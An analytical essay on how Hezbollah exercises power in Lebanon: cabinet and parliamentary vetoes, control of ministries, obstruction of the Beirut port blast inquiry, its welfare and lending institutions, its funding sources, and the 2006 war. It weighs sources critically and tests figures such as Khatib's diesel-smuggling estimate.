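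After the fighting of May 2008, the opposition got the seats it had lacked. The *Doha Agreement ‘On the Results of the Lebanese National Dialogue Conference’* (2008) gave 16 ministers to the majority, 11 to the opposition and three to the president. The majority and the president together had 19, so they could not pass a major decision without at least one opposition minister. The parties also promised not to resign or obstruct the government's work. If they had kept that promise, the opposition could not have used its 11 seats as a veto. IPS (2008) reported that when the cabinet took office that July, the majority received the finance ministry and the opposition foreign affairs.

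Saad Hariri's cabinet of November 2009 appeared to end the opposition's veto. It had 15 ministers from the majority, ten from the opposition and five chosen by the president. By January 2011 the tribunal was close to indicting members of Hezbollah, and the opposition wanted Lebanon to stop cooperating with it. Hariri would not call an emergency cabinet meeting on the subject, and on 12 January the ten opposition ministers resigned. Adnan Sayyed Hussein, a Shia minister chosen by the president, then became the eleventh to resign, which brought down the government.

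The resignations removed a prime minister but did not stop the tribunal. The veto was much less effective here because the court did not need the cabinet's consent to continue. The UN Security Council had established it in 2007 without waiting for Lebanon's parliament to ratify it. Hariri's successor, Najib Mikati, paid Lebanon's share of the tribunal's costs in late 2011, even though Hezbollah and its allies had a majority in his cabinet. In 2020 the judges found a Hezbollah member guilty of the assassination.

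| Cabinet | Members | Needed to block | Ministers on Hezbollah's side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siniora, November 2006 | 24 | 9 | 6 resigned | Cabinet survived |
| Siniora, July 2008 | 30 | 11 | 11 | Veto |
| Saad Hariri, January 2011 | 30 | 11 | 10, and one from the president's share | Cabinet fell |
| Tammam Salam, February 2014 | 24 | 9 | 8 | One short |
| Nawaf Salam, December 2026 | 24 | 9 | 4, including Amal's | No veto |

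Khatib writes that Hezbollah effectively had a veto from 2008 until 2019, because its members and supporters held a third of the cabinet plus one. But in the 2014 cabinet they were one minister short, because Hezbollah's side, its opponents and the centrists had eight seats each. A sympathetic minister in another group could have made up the difference, as in 2011, and Khatib's "effectively" may allow for that. Lebanon also had no president for most of this cabinet's term, so the ministers exercised his powers jointly. For a time, Prime Minister Salam asked all of them to agree on decisions, which let even a small group obstruct. Hezbollah could therefore probably block this cabinet even without the extra seat.

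Nawaf Salam formed the present cabinet in February 2025 with 24 members, two from Hezbollah and two from Amal. Even if the fifth Shia minister, an independent, joined them, they would be four short of a blocking third. Hezbollah's two ministers walked out on 1 December 2026, but the cabinet still sent the Judicial Council, a special court for crimes against national security, a case about explosives seized from the movement (Naharnet, *Cabinet refers Dahr al-Baidar case to Judicial Council*, 2026).

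Hezbollah's side has therefore lost its constitutional veto, but it can still sometimes obtain a delay. The cabinet had postponed the same decision in October, reportedly after Nabih Berri, Amal's leader and the speaker of parliament, advised the president and the prime minister to avoid a confrontation, according to Naharnet's *All you need to know about Thursday's Cabinet session* (2026). If all the Shia ministers resigned, Hezbollah could also revive its 2006 argument that a cabinet without Shia members has no right to govern. That would require Amal's ministers to resign too, and on 3 December Berri ruled out withdrawing them, according to an Al Arabiya report relayed in Israel National News' *Hezbollah's Shiite alliance shows cracks as Amal refuses to leave government*.

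### Empty seats in parliament

Parliament needs a majority of its members, 65 of 128, to conduct ordinary business. The constitution is unclear about the quorum for electing a president, but in practice parliament has required two-thirds, or 86. So 43 absent deputies can prevent an election, while it takes 64 to prevent an ordinary sitting. In *Hezbollah Shadow Governance in Lebanon*, Levitt credits Hezbollah with a blocking third in parliament. Hezbollah itself has 13 deputies, so the claim makes sense only if it includes the party's allies.

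President Michel Suleiman's term ended in May 2014. (Khatib calls this his second term, but he served only one, after parliament elected him in 2008, following Doha.) Hezbollah wanted Michel Aoun, the founder of the Free Patriotic Movement, to succeed him. Hezbollah and its allies used their numbers by boycotting one electoral session after another, and Lebanon had no president for 29 months.

Khatib describes the boycott as a successful effort to impose Aoun, which is broadly right, but the boycott could only stop parliament from choosing somebody else. To win, Aoun also needed votes from outside the alliance. He got them in 2016, when two of Hezbollah's leading opponents, Saad Hariri and the Christian politician Samir Geagea, endorsed him. Hezbollah could probably wait longer than they could because it had its own army and income.

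Khatib also says that Hezbollah used absences to stop parliament from discussing measures it disliked, even before its alliance had a majority. She gives the alliance 44 seats after the 2009 election, while the usual count is 57, against 71 for March 14. She may have left out smaller allied parties. Either number was enough to block a presidential election, but stopping an ordinary sitting took 64 absences, so Hezbollah would have needed deputies from outside the alliance to stay away too.

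The choice of figure also changes the size of the alliance's gain in the 2018 election, in which Khatib gives it 72 seats and its first majority. The gain was 28 seats if the alliance previously held 44, but only 15 if it held 57. The alliance had already been fairly close to a majority for nine years. It lost its majority in 2022, and parliament has postponed the election that was due in 2026.

Hezbollah can block legislation less conspicuously in parliamentary committees, which review and amend bills before the full chamber votes. Khatib reports that Hezbollah and its allies have members on every committee. Those members can push to postpone a review indefinitely, which spares them a public vote against the bill. In the committee for women and children, Hezbollah blocked a proposal to raise the age of consent for marriage because it would have taken power from the religious courts that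 govern family matters. Members from other parties can use the same method, and a postponement requires others on the committee to cooperate or at least be indifferent, so Hezbollah cannot have been solely responsible for every bill that stalled there.

### What the allies supplied

Amal's most valuable contribution has been Berri's speakership. The speaker convenes parliament, so he can stop a measure by not calling a session. Berri blocked the agreement to create the Hariri tribunal this way, and the Security Council acted in parliament's place. Amal has also often chosen the finance minister, who must sign decrees that involve public spending and can hold one up by withholding his signature, without needing a third of the cabinet.

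The partnership with the Free Patriotic Movement brought Hezbollah a large Christian following, which Amal could not provide. Khatib dates the alliance to 2005, but the two parties did not sign a memorandum of understanding until 2006. She argues that Hezbollah could keep a small formal presence in government because its Christian partner delivered services to its constituents and defended its interests. In return, the Free Patriotic Movement gained more ministries than any other Christian party, and Hezbollah had to support its partner's access to state money.

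Khatib thinks Hezbollah dominated this alliance from behind the scenes, and contrasts it with March 14, whose largest party, the Future Movement, could not direct its partners. But the terms of the deal look more like an exchange. Hezbollah spent two years keeping the presidency open for Aoun, which suggests that its partner could ask for a lot. Hezbollah may still have dominated on security, where the Free Patriotic Movement had no means of its own.

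The partners have since become less united. When the Free Patriotic Movement called for a vote of confidence in Nawaf Salam's government in September 2026, Hezbollah's deputies left the chamber before the vote, and Amal's voted for the government. The government won by 68 votes to 12, with two abstentions (Abou Zeid, 2026, *Parliament session outcome*). The 12 votes against it came from the Free Patriotic Movement's bloc (Libnanews, *Salam Government*). More than 80 deputies stayed, so Hezbollah's departure did not affect the quorum.

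According to Abou Zeid, Hezbollah walked out because it could not easily endorse a government whose policies it attacked, or vote against one in which it had ministers. It could have resigned instead. In the view of the newspaper Ad Diyar, cited by Libnanews, it stayed because leaving would have ended its direct presence in the body that makes the decisions. Hezbollah has not confirmed this, but it is plausible, because its two ministers can still run their departments and argue against decisions they cannot block.

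### Steering from below

A party can influence what a ministry does without winning any vote in cabinet. Hussein al-Hajj Hassan of Hezbollah was agriculture minister from 2009 until 2014. In 2011 Antoine Howayek, the president of the Farmers Syndicate, accused him of distributing the benefits of new support measures selectively and overlooking farming areas such as Jezzine, Aley and Zahle where few of Hezbollah's constituents lived. In 2014 the ministry signed an agreement with Jihad al-Binaa, Hezbollah's construction and development association, to provide agricultural services and training. Khatib points out that this let Hezbollah take credit for projects the ministry carried out through the association.

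The health ministry became more important to Hezbollah when its fighters began coming home wounded from Syria. Its nominee, Hamad Hassan, became health minister in 2020, and Khatib wrote in 2021 that Hezbollah was demanding the health and finance ministries in the next cabinet. Its two current ministers hold health and labour, as Hezbollah's television channel, Al-Manar, confirms in *Cabinet Session Approves Referring Dahr el-Baidar Case to the Judicial Council*. The public works ministry is useful for a different reason, because it oversees roads, the airport and the ports. Khatib says Jihad al-Binaa used its ties there to expand Hezbollah's underground facilities with public money. A Hezbollah nominee, Ali Hamieh, later ran the ministry from 2021 to 2025.

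Senior officials often stay when ministers change. A ministry's director-general, its top civil servant, can spend some funds without the minister's signature. A party with a loyal director-general can therefore keep access to a ministry that another party nominally runs. Khatib's example is the Ministry of Social Affairs, whose director-general, Judge Abdullah Ahmad, was a member of Hezbollah. After 2018, when American sanctions had reduced Iran's funding and the wars abroad had become expensive, Hezbollah reportedly persuaded Ahmad to direct more of the ministry's budget and services to its followers. Khatib cites a former employee of the ministry and an investigation by the newspaper Nida al-Watan.

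Recruitment determines who will hold such posts later. Hezbollah helps Shia candidates prepare for the civil service entrance examinations, which is legitimate and probably effective. Khatib also reports a claim that Hezbollah pressed the examining board to lower the pass mark or leak questions, but this is less certain than the tutoring because her only source is one civil servant.

Local government gives Hezbollah the most direct control. Hezbollah and Amal run the municipalities of Beirut's southern suburbs and have joined them in a union that can pool money for projects, much of it from foreign donors. The union has a police force of about 1,000. The state pays their salaries, but municipal employees told Khatib that Hezbollah directs the force through a liaison officer it appoints to each municipality. Unlike in ordinary patronage, these people on the public payroll do police work for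 a party that also has its own army.

Most of Hezbollah's other practices are common in Lebanon. According to Khatib, the other ruling parties also give public jobs to their constituents and draw on directors-general's funds. In the 2018 cabinet negotiations, the Future Movement tried to get the social affairs ministry, which received large sums in international aid for refugees. In 2021 the Free Patriotic Movement wanted the energy ministry, given the prospect of offshore gas. Hezbollah's agriculture minister may have favoured his own voters, but ministers from other parties did much the same.

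Hezbollah stands out most clearly for using civilian offices to support an armed organization. The evidence for this is uneven. Khatib cites a leaked 2010 document from Stratfor, an American private intelligence firm, which alleged that the agriculture minister sold Syrian fertilizer to Hezbollah agents who wanted its ammonium nitrate for explosives. She also interviewed an eyewitness who said that officials falsified transport papers to pass off drugs as seeds. A leaked document and a single witness are not enough to establish either claim. Hezbollah's demand for the health ministry is much better documented, and its connection to the war in Syria can be shown without secret sources.

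### The Beirut port inquiry

On 4 August 2020 a fire in a warehouse at Beirut's port set off ammonium nitrate that the authorities had left there for years. The explosion killed more than 200 people, at least 235 by a recent count. Officials had received repeated warnings about the material, so investigators had to ask what ministers, generals, judges and customs officers had known. These people had the means to obstruct the inquiry.

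The first investigating judge, Fadi Sawan, charged the caretaker prime minister, Hassan Diab, and three former ministers in December 2020. Two of the former ministers, Ali Hassan Khalil and Ghazi Zeaiter of Amal, asked the Court of Cassation to remove Sawan, which it did in February 2021. Sawan's successor, Tarek Bitar, faced many more legal challenges. Nassif (2026), in *Beirut blast, six years later*, counts about 45 lawsuits by politicians and judges the inquiry accused, including requests to replace Bitar and claims that he had abused his authority.

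The lawsuits stalled the inquiry because a judge had to suspend his work while another court considered a request to remove him. If the accused lost, they could stop the inquiry again with a new filing. They also sued some of the judges who were due to hear the complaints. Then retirements left the Court of Cassation's full bench without a quorum, and in 2022 the finance minister, an ally of Berri, would not sign a decree appointing new judges. The complaints stayed undecided, so the inquiry remained stalled.

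Hezbollah and Amal also acted through the cabinet, where their ministers demanded Bitar's removal in October 2021. Najib Mikati, again prime minister, did not convene the cabinet for about three months. He waited for the Shia ministers to return rather than test whether a meeting without them would have a quorum. Outside the cabinet, Levitt says, Hezbollah officials threatened judges and spread disinformation. Arab News' *Lebanon prosecutor requests charges for ex-president Michel Aoun over port blast* also describes a Hezbollah-led campaign to remove Bitar.

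In January 2023 Bitar tried to resume his work and charged Ghassan Oueidat, the country's top prosecutor. Oueidat responded by releasing the detained suspects. Many lawyers and judges disputed his right to do so, according to *تفجير المرفأ... بالأسماء*, a December 2026 MTV Lebanon article that names the accused. The inquiry then stopped for two years.

Not all of this was Hezbollah's doing. The people facing charges include Diab and the former heads of the army, General Security and State Security, as well as Nohad Machnouk, a former interior minister from the rival Future Movement. Several of them had their own reasons to welcome a delay, and anyone who could pay a lawyer could file the lawsuits. Hezbollah's distinctive contribution was the campaign of intimidation and the cabinet boycott it shared with Amal. Levitt also repeats reports that Hezbollah imported the ammonium nitrate for the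 Syrian regime, but no court has ruled on where the cargo was meant to go.

The inquiry resumed after Joseph Aoun became president and Nawaf Salam prime minister in early 2025, following a war with Israel that had weakened Hezbollah. Bitar finished his investigation in March 2026 with accusations against 70 people, according to a judicial official quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Six years on, families of those killed in huge Lebanon port blast* (2026). In September the prosecutor Mohammad Saab gave him a 270-page opinion. The opinion is not binding, and Bitar alone decides whom to indict, according to Yeni Şafak's *Beirut port blast case nears indictment after six years*.

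Saab asked for charges against Michel Aoun, the president for whom Hezbollah had kept the office vacant. Saab says Aoun knew about the ammonium nitrate and did not take the necessary measures. Aoun has filed a complaint over leaks and what he calls fabrications in the press. MTV Lebanon reports that Saab's opinion may recommend sending Aoun to a special council for trying presidents and ministers. Former ministers in the case have argued that only this council could try them. Two-thirds of all members of parliament must approve such a referral, so 43 deputies could block it by voting no or staying away.

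As of early December 2026, there is no indictment, and nobody has been punished for the explosion. The justice minister had expected the indictment by the end of October. Suheil Abboud, who heads the Higher Judicial Council, promises it before the end of the year, according to Naharnet's *Abboud stresses port blast indictment before year's end* (2026). MTV Lebanon reported on 4 December that Bitar was about to summon around 40 of the accused to tell them his decision, and that difficulty notifying them could delay the indictment until early 2027.

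The government has removed some of the obstacles, including a travel ban on Bitar, but a trial would give the accused new opportunities to challenge their judges. Nassif also doubts, with reason, that the security forces would arrest politicians on Bitar's orders. Years ago, Bitar issued arrest warrants for Khalil and for Youssef Fenianos, a former public works minister from another party allied with Hezbollah, but the authorities later suspended both warrants.

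## Welfare, credit and revenue outside the treasury

Hezbollah could make good use of ministries partly because it already had organizations that could receive their money. It runs clinics, schools, a construction association and a lender, all outside the state's administration. Many Lebanese rely on them, and public money funds some of their services.

### The main bodies

Lebanon's militias began offering services during the civil war, to their fighters and civilians in the areas they held. Hezbollah opened its first medical centres in the mid-1980s, around Baalbek and Nabatieh, and founded most of its institutions after the war ended in 1990. *Bricks and Mortar Clientelism* (Cammett and Issar, 2010), a study of where Lebanese parties put their welfare institutions, gives the most systematic count of them. More recent figures for Hezbollah's lender, al-Qard al-Hassan ("the good loan"),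 come from an AFP report on Boursorama, *Al-Qard al-Hassan, société financière du Hezbollah visée par Israël et les Etats-Unis* (2026).

| Body | What it does | Size or legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Jihad al-Binaa | Construction, roads, water, farm training | Public benefit association since 2000 |
| Martyrs' Foundation | Support for dead fighters' families, medical care | Public benefit association since 1995 |
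| Islamic Health Organization | Primary health care | 24 clinics (about 2010) |
| Al-Mahdi schools and related agencies | Schooling | 26 schools (about 2010) |
| Al-Qard al-Hassan | Interest-free loans, mostly against gold | About 30 branches; 212,000 loans in 2020–21 |

Hezbollah also ran four hospitals and al-Emdad, an agency for extremely poor families. Another seven schools, founded by Naim Qassem (now Hezbollah's leader), were closely associated with the movement.

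Hezbollah had only 24 of the 480 clinics in Cammett and Issar's nationwide data, or 5 percent, and about 2 percent of the hospitals and private schools. The Future Movement had more than 40 clinics. But Hezbollah's institutions are concentrated in a few places, above all Beirut's southern suburbs. *Informal politics and inequity of access to health care in Lebanon* (Chen and Cammett 2012) points out that parties also influence health care outside their own institutions, by using their connections to get government subsidies for supporters in hospitals that other people run.

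### From decree to credit

Lebanese cabinets can declare an organization a "public benefit association" on the recommendation of the Ministry of Social Affairs. According to Khatib, the decree exempts the organization from all taxes and fees, and from customs duties on everything it buys. It also makes the organization eligible for government and municipal aid. The Martyrs' Foundation received its decree in August 1995 and Jihad al-Binaa in October 2000. Hezbollah had no ministers at either time, so it did not need a seat in cabinet to get this privilege.

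The Martyrs' Foundation then received money from the Ministry of Public Health. Khatib says this in effect gave it medical equipment, medicines and ambulances at the state's expense. When the COVID-19 pandemic began in 2020, many Lebanese worried that the public hospitals would not cope. Hezbollah widely publicized its ambulances and equipment without mentioning where the money had come from. The treasury had given up revenue through the exemption and spent more through the ministry, while Hezbollah appeared to be making up for the state's weakness.

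The decrees are on record, but Khatib's account of the funding and the publicity rests on an interview with one former civil servant. Other parties have associations with the same status, and it is not improper in itself for a charity that treats patients to receive public money. Hezbollah's case differs because the exemption can cover more than charitable work. Khatib says that Jihad al-Binaa imported construction materials duty-free, and she connects its work to the movement's military construction. Citing a former port official, she also reports that Hezbollah imported goods free of customs through the Supreme Islamic Shia Council, a state institution whose membership it controlled.

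### Whether welfare buys loyalty

The political scientist Melani Cammett has done much of the systematic research on this question. In their 2010 study, she and Issar used the location of a party's buildings as a sign of whom it wanted to serve. They mapped clinics, hospitals and private schools across Lebanon and matched each to the sects of the voters registered in its neighbourhood or village. They mainly compared Hezbollah and the Future Movement, both of which had plenty of money and competed under the same electoral law. They also drew on more than 300 interviews.

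The median Hezbollah institution was in a place where 98.4 percent of registered voters were Shia, while the median Future Movement institution was in a place that was 58.3 percent Sunni. Some of this difference reflects where people live, since Shia are more likely than Sunnis to live in areas with few other sects. To account for this, Cammett and Issar used an index of how mixed each place was, equal to the chance that two voters picked at random belong to different sects. For each 0.1 rise in the index, the odds that an institution belonged to Hezbollah rather than the Future Movement fell by about a third. The index only partly accounts for where people live, because the model compares institutions with one another and leaves out places that have none.

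Cammett and Issar attribute the pattern to what each party needed from its supporters. Lebanese voters at the time chose candidates of every sect represented in their district, so a party seeking as many seats as possible had to appeal to other communities. Hezbollah relied more on its militia and on mass protest, which depend on fewer, very committed people. Some of its programmes gave priority in writing to fighters and the families of the dead. In the 2009 election, Hezbollah ran candidates in only six of the twelve districts with Shia seats, while the Future Movement ran in twelve of the thirteen with Sunni seats.

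Two places strengthen the statistical evidence that Hezbollah was not using welfare to buy local votes. In Jbeil, north of Beirut, Shia were 19 percent of the voters and had a reserved seat, but Hezbollah did little there for years after the civil war. Its welfare services were densest in Beirut's southern suburbs, in two electoral districts where Shia were only 23 percent and 3 percent of registered voters. About half a million Shia lived in the suburbs, many of them from families that had left the south and the Bekaa. They could fight or demonstrate near their homes, and on election days the party drove them back to their villages to vote.

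The data can also misrepresent who lives near an institution, because Lebanese vote where their family is registered, often far from where they live. In Haret Hreik, a southern suburb, household surveys found that 93 percent of residents were Shia, although the surrounding district had a Christian majority on the electoral roll. A clinic there can therefore appear in the data to serve other communities when nearly all of its neighbours are Shia. Cammett and Issar know about this difference and use it in their case studies, but it probably makes Hezbollah's institutions seem more open to other sects than they were. However, several people they interviewed, including some critics of the movement, said that its clinics in the suburbs treated Christians, Sunnis and Druze without discrimination.

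Chen and Cammett studied who received help, which cannot be inferred from a location. They analysed 1,789 responses to a national survey from spring 2008. About a third of the respondents had received financial help with health care. Chen and Cammett scored political activity using eight questions on matters such as voting, party membership and volunteering. After adjusting for age, sex, income, education, need and religious practice, they found that the odds of receiving help were four times as high for the most active people as for the least active. For a woman in her forties, the probability rose from 31 to 58 percent. Volunteers and party members had a clear advantage, but people who only voted did not.

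So parties seem to reward people who work for them more than they buy the votes of people who don't. This holds for Lebanese parties in general, but in the same survey Hezbollah's supporters were only slightly more likely to have received health aid than people who supported no party (34 percent against 31 percent). The figure was 53 percent for the Future Movement's supporters and 75 percent for Amal's. If Hezbollah's following depended mainly on handouts, one would expect a larger gap.

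These raw percentages need some caution because many supporters may have kept quiet in a tense year. Only 121 people in the sample said they supported Hezbollah and only 48 named Amal, although 414 were Shia. The percentages also count only aid for health care, from any source, so they leave out help with school fees or rent, and pensions for fighters' families. Because the survey questioned people only once, its data cannot show whether active supporters received help because of their activity or became active because someone had helped them.

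Cammett and Issar state that their study does not cover the motives of individual supporters. In Good Authority's *How Hezbollah helps (and what it gets out of it)* (2014), Cammett warns that whether Islamists buy support with social services, as is commonly claimed, depends heavily on context, and that people give and accept aid for several reasons at once. None of this research can show how many people would leave Hezbollah if the services stopped.

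### Rebuilding after 2006 and after 2024

Israel's wars with Hezbollah have tested the welfare system by leaving many of the movement's supporters homeless at once. Within days of the ceasefire in August 2006, Hezbollah was handing out cash for a year's rent and new furniture, widely reported as about $12,000 for a family in Beirut. Jihad al-Binaa then created a project called Waad ("promise"), which rebuilt the destroyed apartment blocks in the southern suburbs by 2012. Owners could sign over to Waad their compensation from the Lebanese state, which had received money from Gulf governments. Public money therefore paid for part of the rebuilding, which was done under Hezbollah's name.

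Hezbollah made a similar offer after the ceasefire of November 2024. Qassem, who had become leader after Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, promised up to $14,000 for rent and furniture to families who had lost their homes, and thanked Iran for its help. But he said reconstruction was the state's responsibility. In March 2025 the World Bank put Lebanon's recovery and reconstruction needs at $11 billion, far more than Hezbollah could pay. By then, Lebanese media had reported that al-Qard al-Hassan was delaying payment on some compensation cheques.

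The next war also damaged Hezbollah's means of paying. Israeli aircraft bombed branches of the lender al-Qard al-Hassan on 2 March 2026, as they had during the earlier war, after which it had rebuilt some of them. *'A ticking time bomb'* (Ben Ari, 2026) reports that Hezbollah tried to open a new branch near Tyre, in the south, that summer and backed down when residents objected that it might bring another Israeli strike. The report comes from an Israeli outlet and covers one locality, so it does not show a general loss of support. By 2026 a nearby Hezbollah office, which in 2006 had been a source of money for a new home, also put residents' homes at risk.

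### Where the money comes from

Iran is Hezbollah's largest known source of money, but estimates of how much it gives vary widely. The Pentagon put the amount at $100 million to $200 million a year in 2010. Sigal Mandelker, then a senior official at the US Treasury, said in 2018 that it was more than $700 million. In November 2025 the Treasury claimed that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had sent Hezbollah over $1 billion since January. These figures come from a government that is trying to cut off the money, and outsiders cannot check how it arrived at them. They may also differ in how they count weapons. Nasrallah said in 2016 that Hezbollah's whole budget came from Iran, but he did not confirm the amount.

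Hezbollah has other income, so he was exaggerating. Khatib mentions cash from Shia living abroad, a source that other Lebanese parties lack, but gives no total. She also writes about businesspeople abroad who register companies in Lebanon under their own or relatives' names, sometimes describing the companies so vaguely that officials can hardly tell what they do. She says some of these people may be laundering money or trading in conflict diamonds. Any single estimate of diaspora money is hard to interpret, because a donation from a shopkeeper in West Africa and the profits of a criminal network would both count.

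Public contracts bring Hezbollah money through private firms. In September 2020 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Arch Consulting, which Jihad al-Binaa set up in 2005, and on another construction company, Meamar. The Treasury said the two firms had won public contracts worth millions of dollars, mainly from municipalities under Hezbollah's control, and had passed money to the movement's Executive Council. It also accused Youssef Fenianos, the former public works minister, of steering money to both firms. The Treasury did not have to prove these claims in court before acting on them.

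Hezbollah's rivals often tolerated such deals. Khatib gives the example of Sama, a firm with ties to Hezbollah that held the local rights to the 2014 football World Cup. The government reportedly paid Sama $3 million to show the matches on public television. The state repeated the arrangement in 2018 without a public tender, since Lebanese law did not require one. Shortly before the 2018 tournament, a minister representing Saad Hariri and a member of parliament from Hariri's bloc attended a conference that Sama held in Beirut.

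Income from smuggling is probably the hardest to measure. Khatib cites a press report, based on unnamed sources, that the Port of Beirut brought the state $800 million a year in customs fees when it should have brought in $3 billion. The sources alleged that Hezbollah received a share of the difference. By Khatib's own account, importers and officials connected to many parties cheated customs there, so the missing sum is a poor measure of Hezbollah's share.

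### Testing the diesel figure

Khatib's largest figure is for diesel smuggling to Syria, which she writes made Hezbollah about $300 million a month on average. That would be $3.6 billion a year, around five times the American estimate of Iran's funding for the group in 2018. Her source is an interview with an unnamed military officer, and she refers readers to a 2020 paper on Hezbollah in Syria.

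The trade probably existed. Lebanon subsidized diesel, so it cost less there than in Syria. A resident of the Bekaa told Khatib that people in the border town of Anjar stopped fuel trucks in 2020, and that the drivers showed papers, apparently from the Energy Ministry, allowing them to export the fuel.

Khatib's prices allow a rough check on the figure of $300 million a month. She says that diesel sold for about 9,000 Lebanese pounds in Lebanon and 15,000 in Syria. She gives no unit, but the prices are probably for 20 litres, the usual unit in Lebanon, since 9,000 pounds for a single litre would have been about $6 at the official rate of roughly 1,500 pounds to the dollar. The difference is then $4 for 20 litres, or 20 cents a litre. To make $300 million a month, the smugglers would have had to move 1.5 billion litres a month. That is 50 million litres a day, enough to fill nearly 1,700 tankers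 of 30,000 litres each.

Lebanon imports practically all its fuel, and before the crisis it used less than 200,000 barrels of oil products a day. The smuggled diesel alone would have come to more than 300,000 barrels a day, far more than the country's entire diesel imports. Even if Hezbollah had paid nothing for the diesel and kept the full Syrian price, it would have needed to smuggle 600 million litres a month, more than half of Lebanon's total fuel use.

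Both calculations rest on assumptions that favor the claim. The pound traded far below its official value in 2020, so the real margin in dollars was smaller. Hezbollah also worked with a Syrian army unit led by Maher al-Assad, the brother of Syria's president, and the unit presumably took a share of the money. Khatib says Hezbollah needed the Ministry of Social Affairs to make up for a shortfall in Iranian money, which it would not have needed if it had been making $3.6 billion a year from diesel.

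The price gap Khatib describes could not produce a monthly profit that large. Perhaps the officer meant $300 million a year, which would take about 140 tankers a day, a large but possible number. Or he may have meant the value of all the subsidized goods that left the country. Her text supports neither reading, so the sensible conclusion is that Hezbollah earned money from smuggling diesel, but nobody has reliably shown how much.

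### A lender without a bank licence

Al-Qard al-Hassan dates from 1982 and registered with the Interior Ministry as a charitable association in 1987. It makes interest-free loans in foreign currency, and borrowers usually leave gold as security. Its customers include craftsmen, farmers and small businesses. In 2020 and 2021, Lebanon's banks had almost stopped lending and would not let depositors withdraw their savings. The association said it made loans worth $553 million in those two years, averaging about $2,600 each. Some Christians and Sunnis have also used it, according to Boursorama.

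The association is not legally a bank, so the central bank does not supervise it. Critics say it breaks Lebanon's Code of Money and Credit by taking deposits and transferring money as well as lending. Its defenders can point to its 1987 bylaws, which allow it to make interest-free loans, according to an official who spoke to the newspaper Asharq al-Awsat in a report relayed by Lebanon24 (2026). The dispute is therefore mainly about whether its other services and its size have turned a lending charity into an unlicensed bank.

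The United States first imposed sanctions on al-Qard al-Hassan in 2007. In May 2021 the US Treasury added seven people linked to it and Hezbollah, and said the lender "masquerades as a non-governmental organization". Sanctions of this kind work mainly by deterring banks from serving the target. But Khatib reports that as sanctions increased and the banking crisis deepened in 2019, Hezbollah and its affiliates largely stopped using Lebanese banks and moved their business to al-Qard al-Hassan. Its cash and gold were then mostly beyond the reach of measures aimed at banks.

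Lebanon's own authorities took longer to act, and the central bank did not bar banks and other financial institutions from dealing with the lender, Al-Qard Al-Hassan, until July 2025. An American Treasury official asked Lebanon to close it that November, and in February 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on Jood, a gold-trading company connected to it. LBCI's *Britain sanctions Hezbollah-linked Al-Qard Al-Hassan financial institution* (2026) reported that Britain announced its own sanctions on the lender on 8 September 2026.

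Closing it has been harder because no Lebanese office has clear responsibility. In the May 2026 Asharq al-Awsat report, a central bank source said the bank had no authority over an association it did not supervise. The other official said the Interior Ministry had refused the association its annual certificate of good standing for 2026, but had received nothing from the central bank or the courts that would justify going further. In June the justice minister, Adel Nassar, asked the public prosecutor at the Court of Cassation to investigate, according to an Al Arabiya report relayed in the Bahraini newspaper Al-Bilad (2026).

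On 1 October the interior minister, Ahmad al-Hajjar, confirmed that the case was with the judiciary and said his ministry would wait for the result. Libnanews' *Al Qard Al Hassan perante o tribunal* (2026) stresses that at that point no court had found that the lender had broken the law, and the government had not decided to close it. The delay has a legal advantage, because the lender could challenge a closure made without a court finding. It also spares ministers a direct confrontation with Hezbollah.

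### Filling the gap or keeping it open

Levitt argues that Hezbollah's services make people dependent on the movement and undermine the state's legitimacy. He says they also provide jobs for its members and places to find recruits. The more favourable view is that Hezbollah provides what the state failed to provide. In 2006 the government ran only about five of Lebanon's 160 hospitals. This view explains well how the system began, since the state had neglected the south long before Hezbollah existed.

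But the Lebanese state has a larger role in health care than that number suggests. According to Chen and Cammett, it paid nearly 47 percent of all health spending in 2006. A public programme covered 85 percent of hospital fees and was officially open to any citizen, but some hospitals turned away patients who had neither money nor a voucher from a powerful politician. One hospital director told the researchers that party leaders sometimes called him to arrange beds for their supporters. In a 2015 article for the Beirut research centre LCPS, Cammett also writes that citizens often have to go through parties to get state services.

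In such cases the state has already paid for the service, and the party gains by controlling citizens' access to it. A fair admissions system would remove that advantage, so parties have a reason to resist one, whatever their individual doctors and volunteers want. Cammett makes a related point in *Sectarianism and the Ambiguities of Welfare in the Middle East* (2015), describing sectarian welfare providers as both a product of political sectarianism and helping to sustain it.

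This criticism applies to Lebanon's main parties generally. Hezbollah runs too small a share of clinics and hospitals to plausibly keep the country's public services weak on its own, though it may do so in the areas it dominates. The case against it is stronger on public revenue. Its associations import goods without paying duty, and it smuggled fuel and wheat subsidized by Lebanese taxpayers into Syria.

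Al-Qard al-Hassan does not fully fit either view. The US Treasury says the lender endangers the state's stability by hoarding foreign currency that Lebanon badly needs. But the licensed banks and the central bank ran up most of the financial system's losses of around $70 billion. That total is more than a hundred times what al-Qard al-Hassan said it had lent in two years. People went to the lender because the banks and the central bank had failed. If the courts close it before the banks are lending again, its borrowers will lose one of their few sources of small loans, and they will probably blame the state.

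## Wars and diplomacy of its own, and who answers for them

The Lebanese constitution gives the cabinet authority over war, but Hezbollah raided Israel in 2006, joined Syria's civil war a few years later and opened a new front against Israel in October 2023 without seeking or receiving cabinet approval. Other governments then had to decide whether to hold Lebanon, Iran or Hezbollah alone responsible.

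### The raid of July 2006

On 12 July 2006 Hezbollah fired rockets at Israeli military positions and border villages. Another unit killed eight Israeli soldiers and captured two after crossing the Blue Line, which the UN had drawn to confirm Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon in 2000. Prime Minister Fouad Siniora said he had known nothing about it. His cabinet, which Hezbollah had joined the year before, said the same day that the government "is not responsible for the events and does not endorse them", according to a United Nations summary.

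Two weeks after the ceasefire, Hassan Nasrallah said he would never have ordered the capture if he had seen even a 1 percent chance of such a war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hezbollah Chief Indicates Regret for Kidnappings*. He meant this as regret, but it also confirms that the decision was his.

The war lasted 33 days. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Commission of Inquiry on Lebanon* (2006) cites the Lebanese authorities' figures of 1,191 dead and 4,409 injured, and reports that more than 900,000 people, nearly a quarter of the population, fled their homes. A longer extract in a casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross adds that 30,000 homes were destroyed or damaged and 109 bridges were damaged. Hezbollah's attacks on northern Israel killed 43 civilians and displaced 300,000 people. In Lebanon, the south and Beirut's southern suburbs suffered most,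 so Hezbollah's own constituency bore much of the harm.

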